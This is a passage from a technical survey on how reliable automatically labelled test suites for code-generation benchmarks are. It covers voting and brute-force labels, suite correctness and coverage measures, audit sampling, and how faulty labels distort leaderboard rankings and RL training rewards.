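5. If the dispute remains, discard the large input and record why.

Nobody seems to have tested this order as a whole. Its main advantage is that the small input often keeps what made the large one useful. For example, the list 2, 2 catches the same mistake as 100,000 numbers, and its label comes from exhaustive search. The large input can sometimes stay in the suite as a speed test, because checking whether a program finishes in time doesn't require a label.

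### When a person should decide

People are no better than models at judging by eye whether the output for an input of 200,000 numbers is correct. They should review a dispute once the pipeline has reduced it to something they can work out, or when the problem statement itself is in doubt.

The clearest case for human judgment is a small input on which two brute-force solvers disagree because the problem statement has two reasonable readings. A person should decide which reading is intended, and a model shouldn't settle it by choosing the more popular one.

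A person should also review any problem with many contested inputs. Ten disputes in a suite of 50 probably have a common cause, which could be missed if each is judged separately. A person should also review any contested label that affects the results, for example when several strong models fail a problem only on that test.

Reviewers should write down their own answer from the statement and the small input before they see the competing outputs and the adjudicator's argument. OpenAI's engineers likewise formed their own view before reading the filter's analysis. If a reviewer can't reach an answer from the statement and input alone, the input should not stay in the suite.

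## Measuring how reliable the finished tests are

Label accuracy, the share of expected outputs that are correct, is the most direct measure of a labeling pipeline, but it doesn't determine how many programs get a wrong verdict. As the rStar-Coder figures showed, the same number of wrong labels can spoil a few problems or most of them, depending on how the errors are distributed.

Researchers therefore also measure the verdicts on whole programs. If acceptance counts as the positive result, then

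suite correctness = 1 − false negative rate

suite coverage = 1 − false positive rate.

Many papers call these the true positive rate and the true negative rate. Usage varies, so each paper's definitions are worth checking. Wu and colleagues, for example, use "false-positive rate" for the share of wrong labels. Neither figure is very informative alone, because a suite that accepts every program has perfect correctness but no coverage, and one that rejects every program has perfect coverage but no correctness.

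### The standard experiment

Nobody has a trusted solution for a newly written problem, so researchers usually test their pipelines on old ones:

1. Collect published problems along with submissions that have official verdicts.
2. Hide the reference solutions, the official tests and the verdicts from the pipeline.
3. Let the pipeline build inputs and labels from scratch.
4. Run the submissions on the finished suites. Count how many correct ones pass and how many incorrect ones fail.

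Zheng and colleagues did this for UniCode with 80 human-written problems, about 200 submissions per problem and suites of 50 tests. They also removed parts of the pipeline to see what each contributed. The last column shows how often the pipeline produced a suite that passed all its validation checks.

| Method | Inputs | Suite correctness | Suite coverage | Problems with a validated suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
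| Whole-set vote, as in rStar-Coder | Random | 86.9% | 80.2% | 94.3% |
| Brute-force labels only | Small random | 91.9% | 81.5% | 98.2% |
| Vote among all candidates | All types | 86.7% | 85.2% | 93.9% |
| Vote among the trusted pool | All types | 93.8% | 84.3% | 92.8% |
| Full pipeline with adjudication | All types | 94.5% | 86.0% | 94.8% |

Eighty problems with 200 submissions each make about 16,000 verdicts, but these may not be enough to measure tenths of a point, because one wrong label makes all the correct submissions to its problem fail together. In the extreme case, where each problem's correct submissions either all pass or all fail, the effective sample size is 80, and the 95% interval around 94.5% runs from about 87% to 98%.

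Comparisons between methods are more precise than this because every method faced the same problems. The brute-force check raised correctness by 7.1 points, or nearly six problems. If it fixed six problems and spoiled none, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time. If it fixed seven and spoiled one, that probability would be 7%. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

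Adjudication added 0.7 points, or about half a problem, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. It may do more to keep problems in the benchmark, since the share with a validated suite rose from 92.8% to 94.8%, but that is still less than two problems. (None of the percentages in the last column is a whole number of problems out of 80, so they may be averages over several runs.)

Even when all the labels came from exhaustive search on small inputs, only 91.9% of the correct submissions passed. Faulty brute-force solvers could explain the failures, and so could problems with several correct outputs. The trusted pool's higher rate of 93.8% is odd, because its suites should also contain labels from brute-force solvers. It may be higher because a faulty brute-force solver tends to empty the pool, which removes the problem from the count. Chance could also explain a gap of one or two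 problems.

### Why bad labels can raise coverage

The brute-force check seems to have reduced coverage slightly, from 85.2% to 84.3%. The difference is within the noise, but a drop is also to be expected, because a suite with a wrong label rejects almost every program, including the incorrect ones, and so scores nearly 100% on coverage.

A rough correction is possible if we assume that every wrongly rejected program comes from a suite that rejects everything. With the unfiltered vote, 13.3% of the suites would be like this, and coverage on the others would be

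(85.2 − 13.3) / 86.7 = 82.9%.

The same calculation gives 83.3% for the vote among the trusted pool and 85.2% for the full pipeline. By this estimate, the check doesn't reduce coverage on the suites that work.

*TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents write tests, avoids the distortion by first removing every test that the reference program fails, then counting the faulty programs each suite catches. It also runs each suite three times on the reference program and removes tests whose results change. Without a reference program, the closest substitute is to find suites that reject every available program and examine them separately.

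### How label errors compound

If each label has an independent chance e of being wrong, and one wrong label fails every correct program, then a suite of 50 tests has a (1 − e)⁵⁰ chance of being correct.

| Chance of error per label | Suite correctness with 50 tests |
|---|---|
| 0.12% | 94% |
| 0.5% | 78% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 5% | 8% |

Under this assumption, suite correctness of 94% requires that only about one label in 800 be wrong. Wu and colleagues found that about 5% of labels were wrong when they were chosen by a vote among one model's solutions, without a brute-force check. If those errors were independent, only 8% of correct programs would pass a 50-test suite. In UniCode's experiment, 86.7% of correct programs passed suites labelled by the unfiltered vote. The two groups used different problems, but the gap is so large that the wrong labels must be concentrated in a small share of the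 problems.

Wu and colleagues also have more direct evidence of this. For each of 500 old problems, their pipeline picked one program out of eight candidates, and they compared that program's outputs with 20 known answers. The chosen programs were right on 92.15% of the tests, and 85.0% of the programs were right on all 20. If the errors were independent, fewer than 20% would have been. The programs that made any mistakes failed about half the tests on average. The comparison measured errors in the chosen programs, not in the voted labels, but if most of the solvers share a chosen program's fault, the voted labels will be wrong on the same tests.

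Wrong verdicts also cluster on particular problems. Zhou and colleagues ran 33 submissions per problem on AutoCode's suites for 720 recent problems, and the suites' verdicts differed from the official ones in 1.3% of cases. The suites matched every official verdict on 85.6% of the problems but had at least four disagreements on 2.9%, or about 21 problems. If the disagreements were spread at random, about 65% of the problems would have none, and fewer than one problem would have four or more.

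Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*. They took expected outputs from eight accepted human solutions per problem. When they checked the failing programs against a larger panel, they had to withdraw 125 claims that a program had a bug, 123 of them on a single problem.

Because the wrong labels are clustered, most problems have entirely correct labels. But the errors are also unevenly spread, so checking many labels from a few problems is a poor way to estimate how many suites are bad.

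### Larger suites

Zheng and colleagues chose their mix of inputs by trying suites of different sizes on 48 other problems with 960 human-written solutions.

| Random, adversarial and corner inputs | Total tests | Suite correctness | Suite coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 0 | 10 | 97.9% | 77.0% |
| 10, 10, 5 | 25 | 95.8% | 81.4% |
| 20, 20, 10 | 50 | 94.0% | 87.5% |
| 30, 30, 20 | 80 | 91.7% | 88.7% |
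| 50, 50, 20 | 120 | 91.7% | 90.0% |

Increasing the number of tests from 10 to 50 raised coverage by 10.5 points and lowered correctness by 3.9. Increasing it further to 120 raised coverage by only another 2.5 points and lowered correctness by another 2.3, so 50 is a sensible compromise. The data don't establish that 50 is the best choice, however, because a single problem out of 48 changes correctness by 2.1 points.

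Four of the five correctness figures match a whole number of problems out of 48 (47, 46, 44 and 44), and the fifth, 94.0%, is close to 45. This would fit if each suite either accepts or rejects all of a problem's correct solutions. On this reading, suites wrongly rejected correct solutions for one problem with 10 tests and for four problems with 120. If errors had been independent between tests, at the rate of the smallest suites, correctness would have dropped to about 78% with 120 tests.

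Wrong labels are probably not the only cause of the decline. *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu et al., 2026) used about 11 million submissions to measure several datasets, including CodeContests+, whose labels come from solutions known to be correct. When its average suite grew from 25 to 97 tests, coverage rose from 86.0% to 89.4%, but correctness fell from 85.7% to 83.8%. Voting errors can't explain that drop, but invalid inputs, overly strict checkers and tight time limits all can. UniCode's larger suites presumably have some of the same faults.

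### AutoCode and the existing datasets

Zhou and colleagues compared AutoCode with four existing datasets on 7,538 problems that all of them cover. They used 195,988 human submissions, 26 per problem, half of them correct. "Consistency" is the share of verdicts that match the official ones.

| Test suites | Suite correctness | Suite coverage | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 53.7% | 92.3% | 72.9% |
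| CodeContests+ | 68.4% | 91.4% | 79.9% |
| TACO | 73.1% | 88.5% | 80.7% |
| HardTests | 74.2% | 87.9% | 81.0% |
| AutoCode | 85.9% | 96.3% | 91.1% |

AutoCode leads on both measures, and the sample is large enough to support that conclusion. The paper's margins of error, at most 0.3 points, match a calculation that treats every submission as independent. Even if the submissions to each problem all passed or failed together, the margin on AutoCode's correctness would be about 0.8 points, far smaller than its 11.7-point lead.

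However, all these problems have reference solutions, so the experiment tests AutoCode's inputs, validators and checkers but not labels that come from agreement. Even with reference solutions, AutoCode's suites rejected 14.1% of the submissions that the contest websites had accepted.

Consistency also depends on the mix of submissions. On the 720 recent problems, where AutoCode reached 98.7%, three-quarters of the submissions were incorrect, so a suite that rejected everything would have scored 75%, compared with 50% on the 7,538 problems. The two experiments also used different models to build the tests, and language models wrote the submissions for the recent problems. The rise from 91.1% to 98.7% therefore can't be attributed to any single cause.

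Results from different papers are even harder to compare. The next table shows three groups' measurements of suite correctness for the same datasets. The third set comes from *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which reports problems with one correct answer separately from those that need a special checker. The Cai column uses the smallest version of CodeContests+.

| Test suites | Zhou and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Shi and colleagues, one answer | Shi and colleagues, special checker |
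|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 53.7% | 85.2% | 99.0% | 84.7% |
| CodeContests+ | 68.4% | 85.7% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| HardTests | 74.2% | 68.1% | 98.3% | 86.6% |

Even the order of the three changes, with HardTests best in the first column and worst in the second. This is partly because Shi and colleagues removed invalid inputs, repaired the checkers and copied Codeforces' compiler settings before measuring. Cai and colleagues excluded submissions that failed a problem's public tests. UniCode's 94.5% and AutoCode's 85.9% therefore don't show that UniCode's labels are better. Only comparisons within one experiment, with the same submissions and software, are reliable.

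### Attacking a suite

Coverage depends on which incorrect programs happen to be in the sample. Another approach is to search actively for inputs that break programs the suite wrongly accepts. Shi and colleagues automated this in CodeHacker, which imitates the "hacks" that Codeforces contestants use against each other's programs. It works in two phases:

1. A language model attacks the validator and the checker. It looks for invalid inputs that the validator accepts, valid ones that it rejects, and outputs on which the checker gives the wrong verdict. The model repairs each fault it finds, and people step in for fewer than 5% of the problems.
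2. The model reads a program that passed the suite but failed the official tests. It runs the program on small inputs to test its suspicions, then writes a generator for an input that should make the program fail. Other generators try extreme inputs and hash collisions.

An attack succeeds only if the input is valid, the standard solution handles it correctly and the target program fails. The best model in the comparison, DeepSeek V3.2, succeeded against 64.8% of its targets, but only 23.8% with its reasoning mode turned off.

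Adding the successful inputs to CodeContests+ raised coverage from 85.7% to 96.3% on problems with one answer, and from 84.0% to 96.1% on those with special checkers. Correctness fell by about 0.2 points. The attacks targeted wrongly accepted submissions from the same dataset, so coverage is probably lower than 96% for incorrect programs that CodeHacker has not been run on.

Invalid inputs can inflate coverage, just as wrong labels do. When Shi and colleagues removed invalid inputs from the problems with special checkers, coverage fell from 82.18% to 82.08% because some incorrect programs had failed only on those inputs.

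CodeHacker needs a standard solution to confirm each attack. For a new problem, a brute-force solver can take its place when the input is small. If a program passes the whole suite but its output differs from the brute-force solver's on a new small input, and the solver's output is correct, the suite has a gap that can be filled by adding that input.

Attacks can also expose errors in the official verdicts, which the standard experiment relies on. Xie and colleagues had five coding agents write difficult tests for 106 problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest website, without access to the official tests or the submissions under review. One agent's tests exposed bugs in 589 of 20,375 accepted submissions (2.9%), and the five agents' tests together exposed bugs in 906. The standard experiment counts these submissions as correct, so a suite loses points for rightly rejecting them. A suite correctness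 of 100% is therefore not always the right target, and a difference of a point or two near the top may reflect errors in the official verdicts.

### What human reviewers found

People can also check the generated problems directly. In the review of 113 UniCode problems described earlier, experts judged 111 valid and two (1.8%) invalid. If the 113 are a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of invalid problems is about 0.2% to 6.2%, or about one to 30 of the full set of 492.

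Zheng and colleagues report that the five reviewers, experienced programmers with Codeforces ratings of at least 2100, agreed 92.3% of the time. If that figure refers to validity, it is weaker evidence of reliable judgment than it seems. Two reviewers who each marked a random 4% of the problems as invalid would also agree about 92% of the time, because both would call almost every problem valid.

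A valid problem can still have wrong labels. The reviewers had enough time to find an unclear rule but not to confirm the outputs for inputs with thousands of numbers, so the 98.2% doesn't measure label accuracy.

Wu and colleagues did have people check labels. They drew 150 tasks at random from their generated training problems and recorded three things about each:

| Criterion | Share of tasks |
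|---|---|
| The task is well defined | 90.0% |
| The selected solution is correct | 87.3% |
| The voted labels are correct | 87.3% |

Of the 150 tasks, 19 had bad labels, or 12.7%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 19%. The empty expected outputs described earlier account for 94% of the bad labels. If that share applies to tasks, the new filter would have removed 18 of the 19, leaving one bad task among 132, which is less than 1%, with an upper limit of about 4%.

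This estimate is optimistic because the team designed the filter after seeing the errors in this sample. A second random sample, drawn after filtering, would give a fair estimate. The audit still shows why it is useful to read the failures as well as count them, since an hour spent on the cause of 18 bad tasks can fix thousands of others.

### Do results on old problems carry over to new ones?

Accuracy is likely to be lower on new problems, partly because the solvers may have seen the old ones in training, along with correct solutions. By the earlier formula, a majority of five independent solvers is right 94% of the time if each solver is right 80% of the time, but only 59% of the time if new variants lower each solver's accuracy to 55%. Seed-problem regression could reduce the majority's accuracy further. A generated problem statement may also have an ambiguity that nobody has noticed,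 whereas contestants have had years to find ambiguities in the old statements.

The brute-force check should lose less accuracy, because writing an exhaustive search doesn't depend much on having seen the problem before. UniCode also avoids problems that have several correct answers, so its new problems could be easier to label than some old ones.

The best available test of carryover comes from Xie and colleagues, who collected 41 Codeforces problems from March to June 2026, after the declared training cutoff of the model that built the tests. Three accepted human solutions supplied the expected outputs. A panel of model-written programs that had all passed the public samples then voted on 1,795 inputs. A wrong answer got more votes than the correct one on only 15 inputs (0.8%).

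This is encouraging, because the vote had no brute-force check beyond the public samples. But people wrote these problems, so the models had no seed solution to fall back on, as they might with UniCode's variants. The sample also leaves out problems with several correct answers. The 15 wrong labels could all be in one problem or spread across 15, so anywhere from 2% to 37% of the suites could contain a wrong label.

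There is less evidence for machine-written problems. Experts judged 94% of AutoCode's surviving fast solutions correct, but this doesn't measure label accuracy. Wu and colleagues measured about 95% label accuracy on old problems and found correct labels for 87.3% of their new tasks. These two figures aren't comparable because the first counts single labels and the second counts whole tasks. No published experiment seems to measure the label accuracy of UniCode's full procedure on the kind of problem it was built for.

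### An audit recipe

An auditor can fill that gap for a particular benchmark. The following procedure combines the checks above:

1. **Confirm that every suite works at all.** Run a program that prints nothing, a program that always prints the same value, and several members of the trusted pool. The useless programs should fail, and at least one pool member should pass. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* found that the tests in one released dataset defined a checking function but never called it, so all 252 buggy programs that loaded had passed.
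2. **Search all the labels for known faults.** These include empty outputs, the same output on every test, labels that rest on only one or two votes, and suites that no single program passes.
3. **Draw a random sample of problems.** Don't sample individual labels, because errors cluster.
4. **Write a trusted solution for each sampled problem.** An expert works from the statement alone, without seeing the pool's code or the labels, and tests the solution against a new brute-force solver. The solution then checks all 50 labels at almost no extra cost.
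5. **Investigate every difference.** The expert can be wrong too, so shrink the disputed input until a person can work out the answer. Count the problem as bad if even one label is wrong.
6. **Review the suspicious problems separately.** Look at the ones no model solved, the ones with many contested votes and the ones with very small pools. Keep these results out of the estimate from the random sample, because they would make the benchmark look worse than it is.
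7. **Attack the suites.** For each sampled problem, collect model-written programs that pass the suite and compare them with the expert's solution on new inputs. Small deliberate changes to a correct program provide more incorrect programs for measuring coverage.

The sample size depends on how low an error rate the auditor wants to demonstrate. This table gives the number of problems needed to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the share of bad suites is below a given level.

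| Share of bad suites is below | No bad suites found | One found | Two found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The auditor should fix the sample size in advance, because adding problems until the result looks good makes the confidence level meaningless. Even a sample with no errors leaves some doubt. Reviewers overturned none of the 202 findings in Xie and colleagues' main audit sample, but the upper limit on the error rate was still 1.87%.

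For a benchmark of about 500 problems, 150 is a reasonable sample. At an hour per problem, auditing them takes one expert about four weeks and costs far more than generating the problems did. If the budget allows only 60, an audit that finds no errors can still rule out a bad-suite rate of 5% or more. Hard problems are worth sampling separately, because their labels are the most likely to be wrong and an average over all problems can hide this.

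If the audit leads to a new filter or a change in the pipeline, the old sample can't measure the improvement, so the auditor should draw new problems from the revised benchmark and repeat the check.

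## What wrong expected outputs do to model scores

An audit estimates what share of a benchmark's problems is faulty. To use that estimate, leaderboard readers need to know how much the faulty problems can change a score and whether they can change which model ranks first.

### An error model for scores

Zheng and colleagues use a simple model for this. Let a be the share of faulty problems, p a model's pass rate on the sound problems and q its pass rate on the faulty ones. Its expected score is

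score = (1 − a)p + aq,

which differs from p by a times the gap between p and q. In their example, a is 6%, p is 80% and q is 50%. The sound problems contribute 75.2 points and the faulty ones 3, so the score is 78.2%, or 1.8 points too low. The error can never exceed a, so 6% of faulty problems can move a score by at most six points.

But a q of 50% is optimistic, because one wrong label usually makes a suite reject every correct program, which puts q close to zero. With q = 0, the score drops to 75.2% and the error grows to 4.8 points.

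If a and q are known, the formula can be solved for the true pass rate:

p = (score − aq) / (1 − a).

For the example, that is (0.782 − 0.03) / 0.94 = 0.80.

In practice, an auditor knows only ranges for a and q. The paper's formula for the resulting range of p uses the largest a and the largest q for the lower end, and the smallest of each for the upper end. This fails on the paper's own example, where a lies between 0 and 6%, q lies between 0 and 50%, and a score of 78.2% gives a range "from 80% to 78.2%". Computing p for all four combinations of extremes and taking the smallest and largest results is safer, and gives a range from 78.2% to 83.2%.

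Chance adds a second error, because the problems are only a sample of those the benchmark could have contained. This table uses the same example and gives all errors in percentage points.

| Problems | Error from faulty problems | 95% margin from sampling | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

Adding problems reduces sampling error but does not change the error caused by wrong expected outputs. UniCode has 492 problems, so sampling error is the larger concern there, and chance could account for the 2.6-point gap between its top two models.

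### When the faults don't hit all models alike

If two models have the same q, the faulty problems shrink the gap between their scores by a factor of 1 − a. With a = 6%, a true lead of 10 points appears as 9.4, and the order stays the same. This is the best argument for tolerating a few wrong labels, but it depends on q being equal. When the labels come from a vote, q may differ between models, because a model that shares the solvers' mistake passes the faulty problem, while a model that solves it correctly fails.

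Suppose a benchmark has 100 variants of old problems. On six of them, most solvers applied the seed problem's rule instead of the variant's, and the small inputs didn't expose the mistake, so the expected outputs follow the old rule. Model A writes correct programs for five of the six, while Model B's programs follow the old rule on five of the six.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, 94 sound problems | 72 | 69 |
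| Passed, 6 faulty problems | 0 | 5 |
| Reported score | 72 | 74 |
| Score with correct labels | 77 | 69 |

Model A should lead Model B by eight points but instead trails by two. Each problem with a wrong expected output can cause A's correct solution to fail and B's incorrect one to pass, so the gap can move by up to twice the share of faulty problems.

The correction formula doesn't help if it uses one q for both models. If q is the average of their pass rates on the faulty problems, about 42%, the corrected scores are 73.9% for A and 76.1% for B. Any other shared value also leaves B ahead. Using each model's own q would restore the right order, but measuring it requires knowing which six problems are faulty, and anyone who knows that can fix the labels instead. Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating q with trivial programs, but those would fail all six problems, so the estimate would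 not show that B benefits from the faulty labels.

No published study seems to have measured how often this happens with voted labels, but other benchmarks show that uneven faults can reorder a leaderboard even when people wrote the reference answers. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) corrected a random sample of 100 examples from BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, and retested 16 systems. Some moved by as many as nine places. One system, CHESS, rose from seventh to first as its accuracy went from 62% to 81%. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was only 0.32, where 1 would mean no change.

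That is a much worse case than UniCode. More than half of the examples in an official subset of BIRD had errors, and with only 100 test questions, closely matched systems can easily swap ranks. A 19-point change is still hard to dismiss as chance.

Faults in the grading software can be just as uneven. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined a customer-service benchmark on which a general-purpose agent trailed a specialized one by 13 points. The software graded an episode only if it ended in a certain way, and recorded all others as failures. It graded 98% of the specialized agent's episodes but only 51% of the general agent's. When Liu graded every episode by the same rule, the overall gap disappeared.

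Smaller corrections can also change rankings when scores are close. On another benchmark, Liu re-graded 17 submissions with newer grading code. Only 4 of the 136 pairs of submissions changed order, but one model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

A program can also fail for being too slow, and that verdict can be wrong too. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran the official speed improvements from three benchmarks on four types of cloud machine. On one benchmark, only 11 of 140 improvements met the benchmark's own standard for a speedup in every run. Most of those improvements were tiny, so a small change in timing could erase them. UniCode's time limits leave much more room, but a correct program that runs close to the limit could still pass on one machine and fail on another.

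### Do the tests favor the models that built them?

OpenAI's o4-mini generated most of UniCode's problems and, at its high setting, also ranks first on the leaderboard. To check whether the problems favor the model that generated them, Zheng and colleagues had deepseek-r1 generate another 104 problems and tested six models on both sets. The last column gives scores on LiveCodeBench, which uses human-written problems.

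| Model | Problems by deepseek-r1 | Problems by o4-mini | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 72.5% | 67.7% | – |
| o4-mini | 70.2% | 66.9% | 74.2% |
| deepseek-r1 | 61.6% | 56.6% | 73.1% |
| o3-mini | 51.0% | 55.1% | 63.0% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 41.3% | 42.4% | 53.2% |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 14.6% | 13.0% | – |

The six models rank in the same order on both sets, and the paper reports a correlation of 0.984 between the two columns of scores. It concludes that the results don't support significant self-preference.

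The correlation doesn't rule out modest favoritism. The models' scores range from about 13% to 73%, and a correlation over such a wide range mostly reflects how much better gpt-5 is than gemma. If favoritism had added another five points to o4-mini's score on its own problems, o4-mini would have scored 71.9% and overtaken gpt-5, but the correlation would have fallen by only about 0.002.

The individual scores aren't precise enough to establish favoritism or rule it out. With 104 problems, a score around 60% has a margin of error of about nine points. Deepseek-r1 did five points better on its own problems than on o4-mini's, but gpt-5 gained almost as much. Deepseek-r1's lead over o3-mini, an OpenAI model like o4-mini, was 10.6 points on deepseek-r1's problems and 1.5 on o4-mini's. Favoritism would produce this pattern, but chance or a different mix of topics could too.

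Zheng and colleagues attribute deepseek-r1's better result on its own problems to style, "rather than intentional bias", but an unintentional bias affects a ranking just as much. Their remedy is a mixed version of the benchmark with problems from five generators. This is sensible because it spreads any advantage among the generators, and the order of the models stayed the same there too, but it doesn't remove a mistake that all five share.

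The experiment also varies who wrote the problems, while the bias in the example above comes from the programs that vote on the labels. A more direct test would have two pools of solvers from different companies label the same problems, then grade every model against both sets of labels. Only problems with differing labels could change a score, so an expert could check those by hand. This would still miss any mistake that both pools make.

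Work on AI graders, which judge answers without fixed labels, provides some indirect evidence. In *Benchmark Factory*, a 2026 paper on automatic benchmark creation, switching the grader to another company's model changed the scores but not the ranking. *sudo L7* (2026) used a grader from the same developer as two of the tested models. Both ranked below the top three, which came from a competitor, so a grader's bias toward its own developer's models can't explain which model came first. That argument doesn't work for UniCode, because its top-ranked model is also its main generator.

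### Why faulty problems matter more near the top

Suppose 5% of the problems are faulty and every model fails them. The share of a model's failures that come from faulty problems is then

a / (a + (1 − a)(1 − p)).

| True pass rate | Reported score | Failures due to faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 21% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 51% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |

Wrong expected outputs cause a small share of a mediocre model's failures but most of an excellent model's, and even a perfect model can't score above 95%. The same test suite therefore becomes less informative as models improve.

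Such faults are more common among the problems that every model fails. UniCode's reviewers removed 8% of those problems, while the general review found 1.8% of problems invalid. UniCode's pipeline also slightly raises the share of faulty problems, because it removes trivial problems that all the baseline models solve, and a problem with a label that no program matches is never removed at that step.

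SWE-bench Verified shows how much wrong expected outputs can affect scores. In each of its 500 tasks, a model must fix a real bug or add a feature, and the tests come from the fix a human programmer wrote. Three experts reviewed each task before the benchmark's release in August 2024. By February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, growth in the top score had slowed to six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

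OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them. In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task's tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the task description. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and the remaining seven had other flaws.

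Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, apparently with help from its training data. The tests for one task required an edit_only parameter, which the task description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

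The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the top score rose over those six months. Here q depends on how much of the benchmark a model has memorized, so the flaws can raise scores for memorization rather than skill. A newly generated problem avoids this leak, but a model that has memorized the seed problem can gain in the same way if the labels follow the seed's rule. SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as the replacement, also had many broken tasks.

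Faults that make every model fail can still change the models' ranking by compressing their scores into a narrower range. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had experts audit a scientific programming benchmark on which the best models had stalled at around 60% of the steps. They found 192 defects that made the tests reject correct solutions, including wrong reference answers and unstated conventions, such as which of two valid signs to use. After the corrections, twelve models that had scored between 45% and 60% scored between 84% and 98%.

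On complete problems, Seed 2.1 Pro ranked first on the original benchmark with 17 of 64 solved, two more than GPT-5.6 Sol. On the corrected version, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59, while Seed 2.1 Pro solved 51 and fell to sixth. Most of these results come from single runs, so the original two-problem lead meant little. Some of the improvement may also come from details that Hu and colleagues added to the problem statements. But the change is large enough to show that the old benchmark had mostly stopped measuring differences between the best models.

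### The ceiling set by the solvers

Voting also limits how hard a benchmark can be, because a problem normally gets reliable labels only if some of the solvers can solve it. The benchmark can still be hard for the models used to build it, since the pipeline can draw many programs from the same model. In UniCode, o4-mini solved 66.1% of the problems in one attempt and 83.5% in ten, with no gain after the eighth.

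If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, ten candidates have a 65% chance of including at least one correct program. A good brute-force check can then remove the wrong programs from the pool. If the model solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, that chance is 1%, and the problem will probably end up with an empty pool or wrong labels. Once a new model reliably solves every problem that the pool's models could solve in many attempts, the benchmark can't measure any further improvement.

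Some pipelines lower this ceiling by removing problems that a strong model fails. Wu and colleagues dropped about 36.9% of their generated tasks because GPT-5 passed none of the voted tests. They reason that a task is probably ambiguous or incomplete if such a capable model fails it completely. That is plausible, because even a faulty program usually passes a few easy tests. But they don't report checking the dropped tasks by hand, and in UniCode's review of problems that every model had failed, 92% were sound. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since UniCode counts a problem as failed if a program misses a single test.

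Such a filter can also remove sound problems. In a hypothetical example, a pipeline generates 1,000 problems, 900 sound and 100 faulty. Model M fails all the tests on 200 of the sound problems and on all of the faulty ones, so the filter removes these 300.

| | Solved by model M | Solved by a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| All 900 sound problems | 630 (70%) | 815 (91%) |
| The 700 that remain | 630 (90%) | 665 (95%) |

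The filter has removed every faulty problem, but also 150 problems that only the stronger model could solve. The stronger model's lead has shrunk from about 21 points to five. The filter also gives M an unfair advantage over models of equal ability, because it removes M's worst failures but not theirs.

Filtering with a model can also miss wrong expected outputs if the model's program produces the same ones. For example, some of Wu and colleagues' tasks have empty expected outputs, so a GPT-5 program that only defines the requested function would print nothing and pass.

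Losing the hardest problems is acceptable for training data, because a model learns little from tasks it can never solve, but a benchmark should keep those problems if possible. Evaluators can review the unsolved problems by hand, as UniCode did, or report them separately until they have been checked. Automatic filters are safer if they check for defects that don't depend on difficulty, such as empty outputs or two brute-force solvers that give different answers.

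### When the same tests serve as training rewards

Generated tests can also be used to train a model through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs, receives a reward for each one and becomes more likely to write programs like those with high rewards. Wu and colleagues use the share of tests a program passes as its reward. If one of 20 tests has a wrong expected output, a correct program loses only 5% of its reward, whereas in a benchmark it would fail the whole problem.

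Their training method, GRPO, also has the model write eight programs for each problem and compares each program's reward with the group's average. Suppose one label out of ten is wrong and no program matches it. A program that should have scored 1.0 gets 0.9, and one that should have scored 0.5 gets 0.4 if its output on that test was correct. Both lose 0.1, so the difference between them is unchanged. But a program that was already wrong on that test loses nothing, so the errors cancel only partly.

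Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't work for correlated errors. Suppose four of the ten labels follow the seed problem's old rule, and the two rules give the same output on the other six tests. Two of the eight programs are correct and score 0.6, while the six that follow the old rule score 1.0. The average is 0.9, so the correct programs are 0.3 below average and the wrong ones are 0.1 above. Training then makes the mistake more common, and if that model later joins a pool of solvers, its programs will add votes for the wrong outputs.

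Their own results suggest that moderately noisy labels are still useful. This stage of training raised their two main models' scores on a LiveCodeBench test set from 60.3% to 62.9% and from 64.2% to 67.5%. They didn't train a comparison model on clean labels, so the effect of the errors on these scores is unknown. They reserve their better-verified data for reinforcement learning because they consider wrong labels more harmful there than in training by imitation, where the model copies complete solutions.

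Errors in training rewards are also harder to undo. An evaluator who finds a wrong label can fix it and grade the saved programs again, but a model that has learned from it needs retraining. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the scoring software gave programs credit without running their tests. The researchers could rescore the original model's programs with repaired software, but they had to exclude the models trained on the faulty rewards.
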